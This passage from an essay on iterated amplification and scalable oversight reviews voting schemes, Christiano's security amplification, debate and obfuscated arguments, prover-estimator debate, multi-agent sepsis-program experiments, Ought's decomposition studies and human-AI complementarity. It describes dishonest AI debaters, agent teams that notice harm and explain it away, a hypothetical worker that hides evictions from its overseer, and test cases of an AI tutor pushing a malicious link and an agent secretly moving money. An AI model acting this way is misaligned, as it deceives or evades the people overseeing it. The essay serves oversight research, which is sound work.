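This assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently. Copies of one woman on one morning have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a question that misleads one of them will often mislead all three. If they answered identically worded questions in identical conditions, they would make every mistake together. In the table below, each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and the share of mistakes that all three make together varies.

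| Shared mistakes | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

If half the mistakes are shared, even a thousand voters per step would raise the 60% only to 61%. Voting makes errors more likely on a question that misleads most people. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority vote among three copies is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies is wrong about 98% of the time.

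### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can correct many mistakes when they are mostly independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving twenty disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When leading models of the time tried to write out a whole solution, they nearly always failed with more than about six disks.

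The researchers instead made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. They collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

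where k is the required lead. With one error per thousand answers, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a flawless solution, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system made every move correctly.

Shared mistakes appeared even here. A few positions produced far more errors than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or broke the required format, because both faults were often signs of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

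The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy is known in advance and a worker can learn nearly everything relevant about the past from the positions of the disks. Each step also has one right answer, which every correct worker writes in the same way, so a program can count the votes. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and say that they tested only the first. In preliminary work, they also had agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

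The question "How bad would it be for this family to move?" is much less suitable, because two copies who both answer it well will use different words, and somebody has to decide whether their answers agree.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a kind of voting for questions with many good answers. His aim, which he called *reliability amplification*, was to combine several agents who are probably *corrigible* into a group that is more reliably so. A corrigible agent, in this sense, is honest, volunteers useful information and follows the instructions of the person it works for. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and he wants a group of his copies to fail only one day in a billion.

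In his scheme, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then approves any number of the proposals, and the system chooses at random among those with the most approvals. If one agent is malicious, the other two can outvote it. At best, this lowers a failure rate of ε to about 3ε².

The group needs a reduction of this kind because making a team more capable also makes it less reliable. If one bad member can spoil a team of ten, the failure rate rises from ε to about 10ε. A vote among three such teams then brings the rate to about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/300. If the rate starts at one in 1,000, it falls to about one in 3,300 after one round and one in 37,000 after two, but if it starts at one in 100, it rises to nearly 3% after one round and keeps rising.

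The scheme makes several assumptions:

- Failures strike at random, so that one agent's failure does not make the others more likely to fail on the same question.
- Good agents can recognise bad proposals. If 99 of 100 equally likely answers are good and nobody can tell which is the bad one, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%.
- The agents have similar abilities, since a much cleverer malicious agent could win the discussion.
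- The agents can share a plan. If the winning proposal is the first move in a scheme that only its author understands, the others can't continue when the author fails.

### Security amplification

The first assumption fails when the input itself causes the bad behaviour. Ten copies of Christiano who read the same clever argument for sabotaging a project may all sabotage it. He calls a sequence of messages an *attack* if it makes an agent stop cooperating. *Security amplification* means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He hopes the team can split every question into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack on one person, so that no worker would see enough of an attack for it to work. Repeating the process with teams of teams might eventually make attacks too hard for anyone to find.

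Christiano provisionally measures a question's complexity as −log µ, where µ is the probability that a person picking a question at random would pick that one. Half the time, the person thinks of another question and picks one of its subquestions, so questions that arise in many contexts count as simple. If every question has sixteen subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as nobody could guess the parent from it with a probability above 1/32.

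"What does a kilometre of tram track cost?" easily passes this test, since it could come from hundreds of larger questions. But anyone who reads "Are ten minutes a day for 10,000 commuters worth forty homes?" can guess the larger question it came from almost at once. The moral questions at the centre of the problem may therefore be the hardest to make safe in this way.

The argument works only if splitting keeps producing simpler questions until it reaches a basic set, the basic questions are safe, and a group of corrigible workers is itself corrigible. Researchers can test the second condition directly. One person writing a query every thirty seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and Christiano estimates that ten people deliberately looking for dangerous queries could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random ones. He would be surprised if they found one that worked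 on a careful person. The other two conditions are less certain.

### Finding the worker who went wrong

Some errors will reach the top anyway, and to learn from one, the team has to find out where it started. Wei Dai asked how meta-execution would do this. Suppose the tree forecast 60,000 daily journeys by multiplying 30,000 households by two journeys each, but the new line attracts only 40,000. The team can't tell from the correct total which part of the forecast was wrong. The household figure may be too high, or the number of journeys per household, or both. It's also possible that both are right and the worker who multiplied them forgot that many households own cars.

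Another participant suggested correcting errors the way neural networks learn. A correction would start at the top, and each worker would tell the workers below how their answers should have been different. Dai worried that sending the correction to everyone could take exponential time, while following only the most suspicious branch might miss the cause. The participant answered that each worker needs to handle the correction only once, so a pass takes about as much work as the original computation, though many passes may be needed. In the tree of about 1.1 million people who work for an hour each, each pass would take about another 1.1 million hours.

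Christiano expected to add the mistake to a database of experience that later workers consult, not to repair the tree like this. Using a database avoids assigning blame, but somebody still has to decide what the lesson was, and later workers have to realise that it applies.

Both approaches also need someone to notice the error. The city will eventually count the passengers on its new line, but it will never have a similar measure of whether building the line was wrong.

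### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People sometimes know that a conclusion is false but still can't find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), which describes experiments on *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. People played all the parts in these experiments, and a dishonest debater could often construct what the paper calls an *obfuscated argument*, which rests on many plausible steps and contains a fatal error that is very hard to find.

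A simple example concerns RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater denies that there are any and splits this claim into two, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Twenty rounds of halving produce about a million ranges, nearly all of which contain no factor.

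Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this particular trick, but they built similar arguments for every physics problem they studied. In these arguments, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or can rely on many false claims that the opponent failed to challenge.

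Almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct, so a judge who samples a few will find it hard to distinguish from an honest argument, in which every step is correct. The judge can safely trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

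*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains that more checking does not necessarily help, because each check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the official reviews an argument of 1,000 steps and wrongly faults a sound step 1% of the time. She must check nearly all the steps to be confident of catching a single flaw, but checking just 100 gives her a 63% chance of rejecting a sound argument. Breaking the argument into smaller checks helps only if each becomes easy enough that her lower error rate offsets the larger number of checks.

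The same problem limits amplification. Nobody in HCH is trying to deceive the official, but a trained assistant might produce persuasive arguments if training rewarded them. Even an honest assistant may rely on an intuition that it can justify only with a long and delicate argument, and the people checking that argument could not distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

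*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. This repeats until the claims are small enough for a human to judge. The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, including inconsistencies between rounds.

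Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains little from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low without using vastly more computation than the prover. However, their bound grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

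An honest prover can win reliably only if it knows the correct answers to all its subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, because each step could have only a 1% chance of being wrong even if one of them is certain to be wrong.

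The two sides must also know similar things. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that a much stronger prover could use arguments the estimator can't defend against. He also acknowledges that systematic bias in the human judge could defeat the method.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether or not they are sound. This protects the official from a dishonest adviser, but it also prevents an honest adviser from winning with an unstable argument. Beth Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but replied that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, which required distinguishing unstable honest arguments from dishonest ones. This seems right, because the protocol makes it safer to reject arguments but doesn't let people trust many of the arguments they most need. For example, a comparison of total construction costs may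 be stable if one plan is much cheaper, but an argument about whether the evictions would break a promise might be unstable because it depends on one sentence in an old letter.

An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and they are co-authors on the version dated July 2026. The theorem's guarantee applies to average performance over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one.

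### Honest workers and shared values

Answering honestly and sharing the official's values are different properties. A surveyor who doesn't care about tenants can still report truthfully that forty households live on the route, while a copy of the official who cares about them very much might be tempted to report sixty. Workers in the tree need honesty when they report facts, and the official's values when they decide which facts matter and how much. Honesty is easier to test, because someone can visit the route and count the households.

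Workers with both properties can still distort the official's values together. Suppose each level of a tree condenses the harm to the tenants into a shorter summary, and the details each summary omits make the harm seem 10% smaller. After six levels, the harm seems only 53% as large to the top copy (0.9^6), even though no copy has lied. Voting doesn't help, because every copy shortens the story in the same way. The official may then approve a plan she would have rejected after reading the letters herself.

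In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes how a group of corrigible workers could fail to be corrigible as a whole. For example, ideas that spread well through the group may come to behave as if they had their own aims. He thinks reliability and security amplification could probably deal with such failures.

The other danger can arise when a question is split in an ordinary-looking way. One worker answers "What does the user want?" and another then answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" If the first worker's description of the official's values leaves out the tenants, the second may look for the plan that best satisfies the incomplete description. That plan could even include hiding the evictions from her, since her objections would interfere with it. Christiano later suggested asking what the agent should do *given its best guess* about her values,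 which lets the agent consult her and accept correction. Good sense alone won't prevent such mistakes, because the people in the tree have to know which kinds of question are dangerous. He considers this an important unsolved problem.

### Teams of AI agents

Experiments with current models show that a team can make different trade-offs from a single agent even when every member is the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not message one another.

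Across two tasks, a model's capability did not predict how its teams would behave. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In the second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

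Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often left the problem to someone else or explained it away. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less for the recommender, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

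Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more. It worked best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole team. The lead restored testing and repair, and the document seems to have made the programmers more cautious. On ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead similarly helped Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks.

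Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they used one agent's ordinary behaviour as the baseline rather than anyone's long reflection. The results still weaken the idea that a tree will share the official's values because every worker does. Reading the workers' messages may reveal some of these failures, but it will help less if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, the trend that concerns Lindsey.

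The most effective remedy is also poorly suited to meta-execution. The safety lead could examine the whole program and change any part of it, but a low-bandwidth worker sees only a fragment and can't alter anyone else's work. A separate branch of the official's tree could check the whole plan, but its workers would also have to divide the checking among themselves.

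## Experiments on dividing thinking among people and models

Ought began testing with people in autumn 2018, as Christiano and colleagues were publishing experiments in which a short program did all the splitting of tasks. Later researchers used language models to split the tasks. In 2026, two studies measured whether people oversee a model better when it splits the task for them.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

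Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked for Ought on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared notes document and code editor, then handed both to someone new to the problem. This continued until someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper.

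The players started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total. The organisers thought that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The players spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, so people working alone would probably have solved many more. However, the players spread their time unevenly. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so the other 15 got at most 50 minutes each, which might not have been enough for a lone player either.

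The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The players made a lot of progress, but the mistake was still there when the last of them stopped. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and each player's ten minutes was hardly enough for either. Another chain's answer was off by only a hundred-millionth, which counted as a failure.

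A critic of amplification had predicted this difficulty, saying that scientists with ten minutes each would spend all of it catching up. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the entire turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. For a problem about primes, someone had noted that the solution needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also helped their successors by labelling their notes, striking out dead ends, and sometimes spending a turn tidying up.

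The organisers drew no firm conclusion, because they had not carefully compared the teams with people working alone and could not tell whether the problems, the players or the software caused the poor results. Teams might also get better with practice. A relay is a poor model of HCH because only one person works at a time and each receives everything the earlier players have written. In a tree, someone could have given the faulty function to three people separately, with a description of what it was supposed to do.

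The relay bears on premise 2, that a tree of people who each think briefly would match long reflection. It tests only whether such people can be capable, since a website marked the answers. The surviving bug is still a warning, because more people looked at that program than would look at most parts of the official's tree, and none of them saw it in a way that revealed the mistake.

### Judging one step of an argument

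In 2020, Ought ran an experiment that actually divided a task into parts. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Either way, the expert then built the best case for it from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

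The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step.

Ought combined the judges' answers with a *weakest-link rule*, which counts a claim as true only if every step in its tree passes. To decide whether a step passed, the researchers compared a chosen percentile of the judges' answers with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that. The rule suits an overseer who would much rather reject a true claim than accept a false one. But the more steps a true claim has, the more likely the rule is to reject it. If judges passed each sound step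 80% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with four steps would pass only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With trees two levels deep, which had about four steps each, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true, a *precision* of 0.91. It missed the other 14 true claims, so its *recall* was only 0.42. It classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false.

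Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.8. Other settings gave much worse results:

| Percentile of judges | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best setting comes close to letting the most sceptical judge decide every step. Anyone who had chosen the median judge and a 75% threshold in advance would have found the method barely better than guessing. Ought called the analysis exploratory and the performance brittle. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. Voting helped a small model complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, but it can't help in the same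 way when the typical judge leans towards the wrong answer. The results also don't show whether two levels were better than one, so they aren't evidence that accuracy improves as the tree gets deeper.

One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who saw only those phrases could reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The rest of the review made this clear (one of the group is a college graduate), but the clues were scattered through about 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not fit them into a quotation of about 200.

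Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned it. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap in the argument. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

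Some true claims were also hard to support with short quotations. One review has a paragraph about the small cruelties that a decent woman endures in the film. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence in it is, so a short quotation could not convey the reviewer's opinion. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but had not tried either.

Workers could easily misread a tenant's letter in the same way. Suppose she writes "I can't wait to leave" in an ironic letter about thirty happy years in the house. A worker who receives only that sentence will record her as willing to move, and the workers above will reason correctly from a false report.

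This experiment also bears on premise 2, more directly than the relay does, because it compares people who have a narrow view with a person who has a full one. However, the person with the full view had only read a one-page review, which is far from idealised judgement, and the claims were about what a film critic had written. If judges lose the meaning of a single page when they see it in pieces, it would be optimistic to expect them to keep the meaning of forty families' letters. But better rules for the second expert might recover much of the lost meaning.

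### Texts too long for the model

Language models made it possible to run much larger trees. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could check each step without having read the book, because they only had to compare a summary with the passage or summaries it was based on. The results were usually sensible, and occasionally as good as summaries written by people. However, the method used a fixed way of splitting and put every section through the same process, whatever the reader wanted to know.

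Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to split the text. An ordinary model receives its whole prompt at once. A recursive language model works like this:

1. A program stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model learns only how long the text is, how it begins and how to read parts of it.
2. The model writes code, perhaps to print the first page or to cut the text wherever a new letter starts.
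3. The code can call another model on any piece of the text, as often as necessary, and store the replies in new variables.
4. The model sees a short extract of whatever the code prints, then writes more code.
5. The process ends when the model puts its answer in a variable called Final.

If the official had 20,000 letters about the eastern line, the model could write a loop that asks a second model about each letter, "Does the writer oppose the line, and why?" Ordinary code could then count the replies, so no model would have all the letters in its context.

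At a recursion depth of 0, the model can use the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can call further recursive ones. The researchers used GPT-5, a leading model at the time, at the top level and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. They tested the method on four kinds of question: understanding a large body of computer code, piecing together an answer from 1,000 documents, labelling and counting the entries in a long list, and finding every *pair* of entries that meets some condition. The last row of the table below is for OpenCode, a coding agent that kept the text in a file.

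| Method | Code | 1,000 documents | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCode with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

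(The first three columns show scores out of 100. The last shows a measure that combines precision and recall, also out of 100.)

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they did not fit into its context. The lists did fit, so length alone does not explain the gains there. The gain was largest on the pairs. A list of 1,000 entries has about half a million pairs, and a model that reads the list once has no practical way to consider them all. But OpenCode slightly beat recursion on the documents and came close to recursion's best score on the code. For finding a few relevant facts in a large amount of text, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text outside the model rather than from calling other models.

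At depth 1, a question cost between 11 and 99 cents on average, depending on the task. GPT-5 alone averaged 13 to 16 cents on the three tasks it could attempt. The typical recursive run was cheaper than the typical run of GPT-5 alone, but a few recursive runs went wrong and made so many calls that they raised the average. Zhang and colleagues leave controlling these costs to future work.

Amplification needs assistants that help more than they hurt, so more depth did not always improve scores. With Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, the score on the code questions fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3. The model often wrote code that would not run, and when its assistants were recursive too, they made the same kind of mistake and passed their failures up to the model that called them.

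On a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%. As a recursive model it solved 50.6% overall, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With hints about how to divide the problems, the recursive model solved 65.6% overall and did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. Apparently the model could solve the parts but, in some subjects, lacked a good way of finding them, which is what Wentworth had said about people in companies.

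These experiments bear mostly on the capability part of premise 2, with a model in place of the person, but they also offer some support for premise 3. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 records of the larger Qwen model working recursively on unrelated tasks, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%. This is encouraging for Christiano and colleagues' expectation that a model would learn how a person splits questions from relatively few examples. But the examples here came from another model rather than a person, and imitating how a program searches a long text is probably easier than imitating how the official decides which of a plan's effects deserve a question.

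### How close this comes to meta-execution

A variable that holds an unread text acts as a pointer. The model can split the text in half, pass one half to an assistant and store the reply, all without reading the text, much as the worker in the bus-shelter example passed on the rest of the list. In both designs, the model or worker can therefore operate on a very large object while seeing only a small part of it.

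Meta-execution and recursive language models differ in ways that matter for safety. Meta-execution never changes a message, but code in a recursive language model's Python session can overwrite a variable. This poses the risks to other workers that led Christiano to avoid shared memory. An assistant in a recursive language model ends once it replies, so a worker can't ask the copy that read the tenants' letters a follow-up question. In that respect, recursive language models resemble weak HCH with pointers to data.

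There is also no indirection, because the model at the top decides for itself what code to write, with no tree of smaller decisions that anyone could inspect. If it never writes code to examine the evictions, the record will show the omission but not the reason for it. Christiano's budgets would also limit the runaway costs.

Finally, the method doesn't limit how much text each worker sees. The code may pass an assistant a very long passage, including one that contains a manipulative argument. Zhang and colleagues wanted better answers to long questions, so they had no reason to forbid this. The method's success supports the claim that workers can share a problem too large for any one of them, but it doesn't show that low-bandwidth workers could do so.

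### Familiar steps in unfamiliar problems

Yang and colleagues argue that limiting what a model sees can help it learn the right rule, because this hides misleading shortcuts. In September 2026 they measured the size of the effect by training two small networks on the same nested arithmetic problems, in which only the last digit of each result counts. One network read the full record of the calculation so far, and the other read only the subproblem it was working on.

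On calculations as long as those in training, both networks were right at least 99.6% of the time. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the network with the narrow view scored 99.3%, but the one with the full record scored 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, they scored 76.4% and 9.7% respectively. The network with the narrow view did worse at that length because some of the individual subproblems were longer than any it was trained on.

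The researchers then planted false clues. In one version, the answer's position in the record, odd or even, always matched the right answer during training but no longer did in the test. Across six such clues, the network with the full record got at most 15% of the test problems right and followed the clue in 70% to 99% of cases. The other network, which could not see the clues, got at least 86% right.

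This bears on premise 3 and raises a problem for distillation. The distilled model no longer works on isolated pieces, so it could learn a shortcut such as judging plans by cost alone. The team it imitates would be less likely to make this error because separate workers assess cost and evictions. Developers could keep the separate calls for unfamiliar questions and accept the extra expense. Yang and colleagues did not test distillation, so this remains a guess.

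Their guarantee also covers only subproblems that the model was trained on, though these may appear in new contexts. This limit is often easy to miss in arithmetic. If the official's city faces a kind of harm that no training question mentioned, isolating that harm in its own context will not help the model assess how bad it is.

### People who oversee with a model's help

Amplification works only if the person can use a model's knowledge without adopting its mistakes. Researchers in *human-AI complementarity* study much the same problem when they ask whether people and models that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone.

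The most encouraging result comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and a model each fact-checked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The model was right about 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of the people about 80.6%. Using the people's verdicts only where the model was unsure raised accuracy to 89.3%. Giving those people the evidence the model had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the model's verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. The model divided each sentence into separate claims, but the study didn't measure what that contributed.

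In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) directly tested dividing questions between a model and people. GPT-5-mini split each question into nearly nine subtasks on average, answered them all and gave a confidence level for each answer. People then worked on the roughly one-fifth of subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tried this on the questions where the model was least confident and reported results for 122 of them. The table shows how many final answers were right, using a majority vote among the people.

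| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Divided by the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Understanding long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

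Dividing the thinking lowered the total score from 35.2% to 29.5%. The whole loss came from the deception questions, where correct answers fell from nine to zero. On the other 105 questions, the divided method got 36 right and people alone got 34. The groups are small, so a difference of two or three answers means little, but the fall on the deception questions is hard to attribute to chance.

The model's choice of subtasks explains this result. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. People had to say whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which concerned the tutor's behaviour. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet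 columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and passed none to a person.

On the long stories, the divided method did better than unaided readers mainly because the model did the reading. The model passed almost no subtasks to people, and the divided method answered exactly as many questions correctly as the model alone. Fact-finding is the better example of shared work. Many of those questions had several steps that a person could look up separately, and nearly half of the subtasks went to people.

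In iterated amplification the person writes the subquestions, so this study is not direct evidence about how well people divide problems. It is more relevant to H', the model that writes subquestions in the person's place. If H' is asked whether the adviser who recommended plan A can be trusted, it might write a dozen competent questions about the price of tram track, and the final answer could be wrong even if every reply was accurate. This bears on premise 3 because the trained procedure would then differ from the tree of people it is supposed to imitate.

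In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the method. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. This time the model, a Google Gemini model, had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest blank. It could then split unresolved subtasks further, and the person reviewed the final answer.

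The collapse on deception did not recur. On the test questions from a collection of models' lies, majority votes were right 48.0% of the time with division and 46.9% without. Division raised accuracy over all the questions from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the gain came entirely from questions the model itself had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points. Where the model's answer was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

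In 1,000 typical questions, the model would get roughly 366 wrong. People working alone would answer about 132 of those correctly, but people with the divided task only about 80. Dividing the task would still raise the total, because people would get about 73 more of the other 634 questions right. But an overseer is needed mainly for the questions the model gets wrong. On detailed plans that were actually unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

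Division itself may not be the cause. Shi and colleagues also showed people three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet without dividing the task, and their accuracy where Sonnet was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With both kinds of help, people see the model's answers. In one of the question sets, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The comparison is limited because the researchers tested each kind of help in a separate group and can't show that they assigned people to the groups at random.

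The participants were also paid online workers, not experts or copies of one careful official, who might be more vigilant. But the standard form of amplification gives her a finished answer to every subquestion, much like the help that made people less independent. If she tends to accept wrong replies, the next model will learn from answers that contain those errors. Giving her evidence instead of verdicts, as Jain and colleagues did with their participants, would be sensible but slower, and those participants stopped benefiting from the evidence as they gained practice. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice, but have not yet tested this.

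Shi and colleagues found a reason to keep people involved. Mistakes made by people and a model were less correlated (0.41) than mistakes made by two models (0.60). A judge who could always tell whether the people or the model had the right answer would have scored about 77% or 78%, depending on the model. None of the methods for choosing between them came consistently close to that score.

Almost all the questions in these experiments have an answer key, and a team could match every key without sharing the official's considered values. One set used by Shi and colleagues instead asks which of two replies from an AI assistant is better, and the right answer is whichever one the original user preferred. On the 412 test questions of this kind, the majority vote agreed with the user 46.1% of the time without help and 44.7% with the divided task. The raters saw less of the conversation than the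 user had, which may explain part of the disagreement. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the question about the forty households. However, it measures whether strangers can guess a user's immediate preference, and the user might have chosen differently after a year's thought.

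## What evidence could show that the procedure tracks considered judgement

Nobody can directly test whether a tree of the official's copies tracks her idealised judgement, because nobody has ever observed an idealised judgement to compare with the tree's answers. Researchers can only compare the procedure (the tree, or a model that imitates it) with a stand-in that people can produce, such as what the official thinks after a week. They then have to argue that agreement with the stand-in is evidence of agreement with the ideal.

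### Four stand-ins

| Stand-in | What agreement with it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The same person after days of reflection | The procedure applies her values with more thought than her first answer had | Whether years of thought would lead her elsewhere |
| An expert judging for a non-expert | A team of non-experts can see what a better-informed person sees | Whether the non-expert would weigh things as the expert does |
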